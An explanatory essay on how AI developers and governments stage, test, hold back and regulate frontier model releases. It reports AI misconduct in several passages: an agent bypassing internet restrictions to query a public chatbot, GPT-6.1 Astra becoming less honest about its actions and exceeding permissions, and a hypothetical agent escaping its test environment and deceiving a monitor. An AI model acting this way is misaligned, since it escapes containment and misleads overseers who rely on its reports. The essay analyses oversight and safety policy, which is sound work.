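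Cappelen and colleagues call the denial of that premise Optimism. They argue that safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, because making disasters less frequent only lengthens the wait for a larger one. They see three obstacles to this. First, safety measures depend on people and devices that can never be perfectly reliable. Second, each step towards perfection is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Third, even if developers use AI's growing power to strengthen their defences, the balance between defence and harm will fluctuate, and harm may briefly get ahead when the stakes are very high.

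The first obstacle, unreliable people and equipment, also limits the hopeful case in which the risk of ruin falls with each trial. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves with each trial, it is about 1 in 100,000 by the eleventh. But if unreliability keeps it from ever falling below 1 in 1,000, another 1,000 trials at that risk carry a 63 per cent chance of ruin. Trial and error is therefore likely to avoid ruin only if people and equipment are extraordinarily reliable or the number of dangerous trials is limited.

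A second reply, Mitigation, is that failure will come but need not do more damage when it comes later. The bystander could put a net under the climber. Limits on an AI agent's permissions serve the same purpose, as long as they still work when the agent is more powerful.

The remaining reply, Holism, is to judge the choice by all its consequences, not just the first failure. People might learn more from a serious first failure than from a trivial one, or the benefits of the AI in the meantime might outweigh the damage. Cappelen and colleagues think all three replies face serious difficulties.

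Advocates of gradual deployment can accept part of the argument. If a failure is coming anyway, it is better for it to happen while the system is weak and has few permissions, so a safeguard that only hides faults until later can make the failure worse. But small trials are meant to make failures happen early, as are tests designed to provoke them, so the argument gives no reason to object to either.

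AI development also differs from the climber's story in what happens after a failure. The climber breaks a few bones and her climb ends, but an AI developer can resume work the following month. An early failure therefore prevents a larger one only if it changes what the developer does next. Withholding safeguards in the hope of an early lesson would mean accepting thousands of deaths for something the developer might have learned from a contained test with far less harm.

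## What do developers and governments require before and after release?

OpenAI has long defended releasing AI models in steps and learning from their use. In September 2026 it added a requirement for written evidence of safety before a company continues training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. The law has changed less. European and American rules mostly require developers to assess risks, publish their methods and report serious incidents. They rarely let officials stop a release in advance.

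### OpenAI's changing position

In 2023, OpenAI argued that releasing successively more powerful systems gives society time to adapt while the stakes are fairly low, and makes it less likely that developers will have only one chance to get a dangerous system right. It also said that planning without experience was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. But it wrote that the balance of benefits and harms could shift, for example if releases helped malicious people or sped up an unsafe race, and that it would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. It did not explain how anyone would recognise that the balance had shifted.

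Two years later, OpenAI made the stronger claim that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". It based this on its new belief that AI improves continuously, in which case the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. If AI were to become powerful in one sudden jump, developers could prepare only by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might instead test it in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only what the AI had produced, such as a tool.

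Steady improvement in a model can cause a sudden increase in danger. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes ten steps, and a model has to get every one right. A model that succeeds at each step half the time completes the attack about once in 1,000 attempts. If later versions succeed at 70 and then 90 per cent of steps, they complete it in about 3 and then 35 per cent of attempts. The success rate per step rises by 20 percentage points each time, but people who used the first version would almost never have seen the attack succeed.

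Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, considered GPT-2's staged release to be iterative deployment already. According to Nolan, he also had a broader objection to the 2025 text: he feared it created a burden of proof under which OpenAI would act on people's concerns only if they had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and would otherwise keep releasing models.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a developer has watched a million conversations without seeing a serious failure. By the rule of three, she cannot rule out a failure rate of 3 in a million, but her critics cannot show that such failures exist. She can release the model if the critics have to prove it is dangerous. But if she has to show that failures are rarer than one in 10 million, she must wait until she has watched about 30 million conversations without one.

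In its text, OpenAI commits to testing before and after release, and to working on some dangers before they cause harm. It does not state the rule that Brundage feared, but it also doesn't say how much evidence a release requires. Robert Trager, the Oxford governance researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI had not made the case that its new standards were better than its earlier ones. He also doubted that each system would differ as little from the last as OpenAI assumed.

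The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for current models, subject to proper precautions. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he argues that it works only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop. He expects "phase changes" between models, after which old safeguards stop working or no longer match the new threats. He thinks GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model may already have been such changes. He similarly defends OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, even though the fears about it look silly now, because the company tested them while it could still switch the model off.

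A developer who took this advice would decide before each release what result would make her halt. OpenAI had a general version of such a rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three companies' policies and finds that all of them set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate. The companies also plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. However, each company wrote its own policy and could revise it.

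### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to development and deployment. Deployment here includes releasing a system to a few users or using it for certain real tasks.

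Suppose a developer wants to train an agent to write software, and claims that the training will harm nobody outside the company. She might support this with three narrower claims:

- The agent seldom tries to leave its test environment.
- The environment would hold it if it did try.
- A monitor would stop it in time if it got out.

She then needs evidence for each claim, such as records of earlier runs for the first and staged escape attempts for the second. Reviewers can challenge the evidence or the reasoning. They might point out that an agent skilled enough to escape may also know how to deceive the monitor, so the last two claims could fail together. A list of passed tests would not reveal this weakness, because it does not include the reasoning that connects the tests to safety.

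OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal, but doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. In *Safety Cases*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues are hopeful about the approach but list open questions about how to carry it out.

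卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. Once the team has written its case, another team member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The last rule addresses a failure in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, when staff received alerts but let the test continue.

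The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the proposed guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI extended its controls in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, the company relies more on the model's good behaviour and on limits built into the product.

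Safety cases still depend on trial and error, because much of their evidence has to come from earlier runs, smaller models and attempts to break the safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale to gather such evidence. This moves some of the trial and error to before release, when a model's mistakes should affect fewer outsiders. But a small run may not reveal what a large one will do.

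A safety case also depends on the people who review it, and the three people with a veto all hold senior posts at the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz argues that the board and technical staff should ideally have vetoes too. He would also treat a model's attempt to break the rules as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This is sensible, because a blocked attempt is as much evidence of a model's tendencies as a successful one.

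Outsiders have begun to check some of the evidence. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

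In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for outside evaluators.

### Holding models back

OpenAI made three decisions in 2026 that rest on different assumptions about what tests can show.

Security was the main worry with GPT-6 Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI said that Astra models might have a critical level of cyberattack ability, and that it now required its strictest safeguards for work with them. Many training and testing jobs stayed paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. The company also required the model to pass alignment tests before more employees could use it, and monitored its complete sequences of actions, including its written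 reasoning. OpenAI released Astra in September. This approach relies on tests to catch enough misbehaviour before employees start using the model, and on monitoring to catch much of the rest.

Staging access to a model that is good at finding security flaws can also give defenders time to fix them before attackers get the model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described a "defenders window", a limited time in which defenders can use frontier AI to strengthen important systems before powerful attack tools become widespread. If hospitals need 60 days to repair their software and everyone gets the model after 20, attackers have 40 days to exploit the remaining flaws. Giving defenders access first can reduce harm even if the developer learns nothing from the trial, but only if the defenders make the repairs and attackers cannot get an equally good model elsewhere.

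OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it had become less honest about its own actions and more likely to exceed its permissions. The company acted on its test results without waiting for complaints. A small public trial might have shown how often the faults caused trouble, but OpenAI already knew they existed. It hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and use it in later versions. Altman described the decision to withhold the model as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

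The third decision was the pause in September, after an agent bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The pause affected the company's most capable models, which did not include GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI stopped because its containment had failed, regardless of the models' test scores, and more experience with users would not have fixed that failure.

Anthropic's latest delay comes even earlier in the process, moving the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes Amodei, the company's chief executive, as saying that no safety or security incident caused the delay. He added that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety or security was unsatisfactory by January. Dozens of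 technical staff have moved to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Nobody can test the model before it exists, so the delay is useful only as far as this work succeeds.

### The case for resilience

In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend putting less effort into keeping dangerous models from the public and more into helping society cope with them. They think nobody can predict AI's effects well enough to base policy on estimates of the probability of disaster, so they prefer measures that help whether AI turns out to be ordinary or extremely dangerous, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better defences against cyberattack.

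They also argue that prevention can make society more fragile. To keep powerful AI from spreading, governments would have to restrict who may build it, which becomes harder as the knowledge spreads and the cost falls. If the restrictions worked, a few companies would supply everyone, and one flaw in their models could affect the whole economy. Wildavsky made the same argument for having several sources of energy.

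Some defences also work better outside the model. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email often can't distinguish a shoe seller from someone trying to steal passwords. An email filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead. Stronger filters also protect people from emails written by models without safeguards.

This case is persuasive for harms that are common, limited and visible, but weaker when harm comes faster than the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly in important work, which would give people time to adjust. But slow adoption by customers offered no protection in the Hugging Face attack, because the main model was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release.

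David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, makes a related objection. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he argues that optimistically fixing problems as they appear will fail once autonomous agents emerge. He asks readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware gangs and lock up hospitals' systems. He wants AI companies to resemble nuclear plants and busy airports, where several independent safeguards stand between a human error and a disaster.

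Resilience and prevention conflict less than this dispute suggests. Hospitals with good backups would recover sooner from such an attack whatever OpenAI required before release, and having backups doesn't justify skipping tests. The two sides conflict when governments must decide whether to keep a model from the public or limit how many companies may build one.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats the most capable general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, try to provoke failures as part of evaluating the model, and reduce the risks found. Stricter rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their makers must show that a system meets the Act's requirements before they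 sell it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model by the day they release it. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers less time to report most incidents.

| Law | Before or at release | After release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce risks | Report serious incidents; the Commission can order a restriction, withdrawal or recall | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
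| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Show that the system meets the Act's requirements | Monitor use; report serious incidents; correct, withdraw or recall faulty systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
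| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | Report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Except for high-risk systems in Europe, these laws mostly let developers decide whether to release a system. Developers must describe their tests, but they do not need government approval or an outside audit. SB 53 gives California no power to recall a model. The European Commission can order a recall, but this helps mainly when the developer runs the model on its own computers.

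The laws also focus on released models, although several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the European and Californian laws. The framework covers models OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets round human oversight. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's proposal to close part of this gap. If a model under development or evaluation breaks through another organisation's security and gains significant access to its protected systems, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly.

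Governments may require audits next. When Lehane's article appeared on 9 September 2026, California's legislature had passed two bills that were awaiting the governor's decision, one to designate independent organisations that assess AI risks and another to set standards for AI auditors. Massachusetts was considering a law that would include independent audits. Lehane also called for mandatory federal rules and said that OpenAI now supported some bills it had not endorsed before, because models had recently become much more capable.

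On 30 November, Amodei proposed going further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build and govern it, including whether developers are willing or required to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, describes his five principles for a federal law:

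- Companies would assess risks before they train or deploy a powerful model.
- Government-approved testers and auditors could block an unsafe one.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access like that of employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a stronger one.
- Companies could not train or deploy more capable models until they met matching safety standards.

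States could add stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed every rule. Congress has not enacted these proposals, and some critics consider them too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

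A court could also restrict a product already in use. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was willing to work with states on industry-wide rules.

### Competition and shorter stages

Staged release slows a company down, which may let its rivals overtake it. But if daily use stays the same, cutting a trial from 30 days to ten triples the highest failure rate that is still consistent with seeing no failures. OpenAI decided to scrap the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, less than a month after releasing Astra. At that pace, the company has little time to learn from one model before it must decide about the next.

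Releasing a model can intensify competition among developers. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT's most important effect was to set off a surge of spending on AI and give OpenAI far more money and attention. Besides any lessons OpenAI learned from users, the release gave other developers a reason to hurry. People who argue for iterative deployment usually count the lessons from a release but not this effect.

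Anthropic's planned waiting period suggests how much competition may shorten a voluntary stage. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company plans to try waiting 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a serious fault takes 30 days of testing to find on average, and is equally likely to turn up on any day until it is found, the chance of finding it is 37 per cent within 14 days, 86 per cent within 60 and 95 per cent within 90. Anthropic may have chosen 14 days for other reasons, since this is its first trial, but a company that waited 90 days when its rivals did not would give them a much larger advantage.

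A rule that binds every company in a country would reduce this problem, much as the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose holds back firms that would otherwise take too many risks. But it would not bind companies abroad, and President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up. Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres, so that American companies can be careful without China catching up. This depends on the controls working, and it does not address competition between the American companies.

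Companies could instead agree among themselves to slow down, but competition law may forbid some such agreements. Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic hold back its next large models while OpenAI was being cautious, without announcing any commitment. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a joint body for safety standards by early 2027. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on the same day as Amodei's proposals, defends commercial competition because it drives progress, gives people a choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

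### Weights that nobody can recall

Every later safeguard in a staged release depends on the developer's control of the model, and developers give up that control when they publish the weights. Mowshowitz therefore thinks developers can release a model more boldly as long as they keep its weights private.

A developer could offer a model as a hosted service for a year and then publish the weights. The year of use would reveal many ordinary faults, but it would be weak evidence about deliberate misuse, because someone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to remove the safeguards that the hosted version had. In its 2025 text, OpenAI says that a developer considering sharing weights should examine how a malicious person could feasibly modify the model. The developer could do this by retraining copies before publication and measuring what they can do, though outsiders may later find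 methods that the developer did not try.

OpenAI does not want safety rules for frontier models to become general restrictions on open ones. Lehane argues that most open models compete on cost, speed and control, and that some organisations need to run a model on their own computers. He also expects open models to approach today's frontier over time. If he is right, withholding the weights of a dangerous model delays open access to similar capabilities, and the value of that delay depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

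Theft of the model's weights would end that period early. A stolen copy is as hard to recall as a published one, and the thief can use it without the monitoring the developer relied on when judging the model safe enough to release. One reason Anthropic gave for delaying its next model was to protect its weights better.
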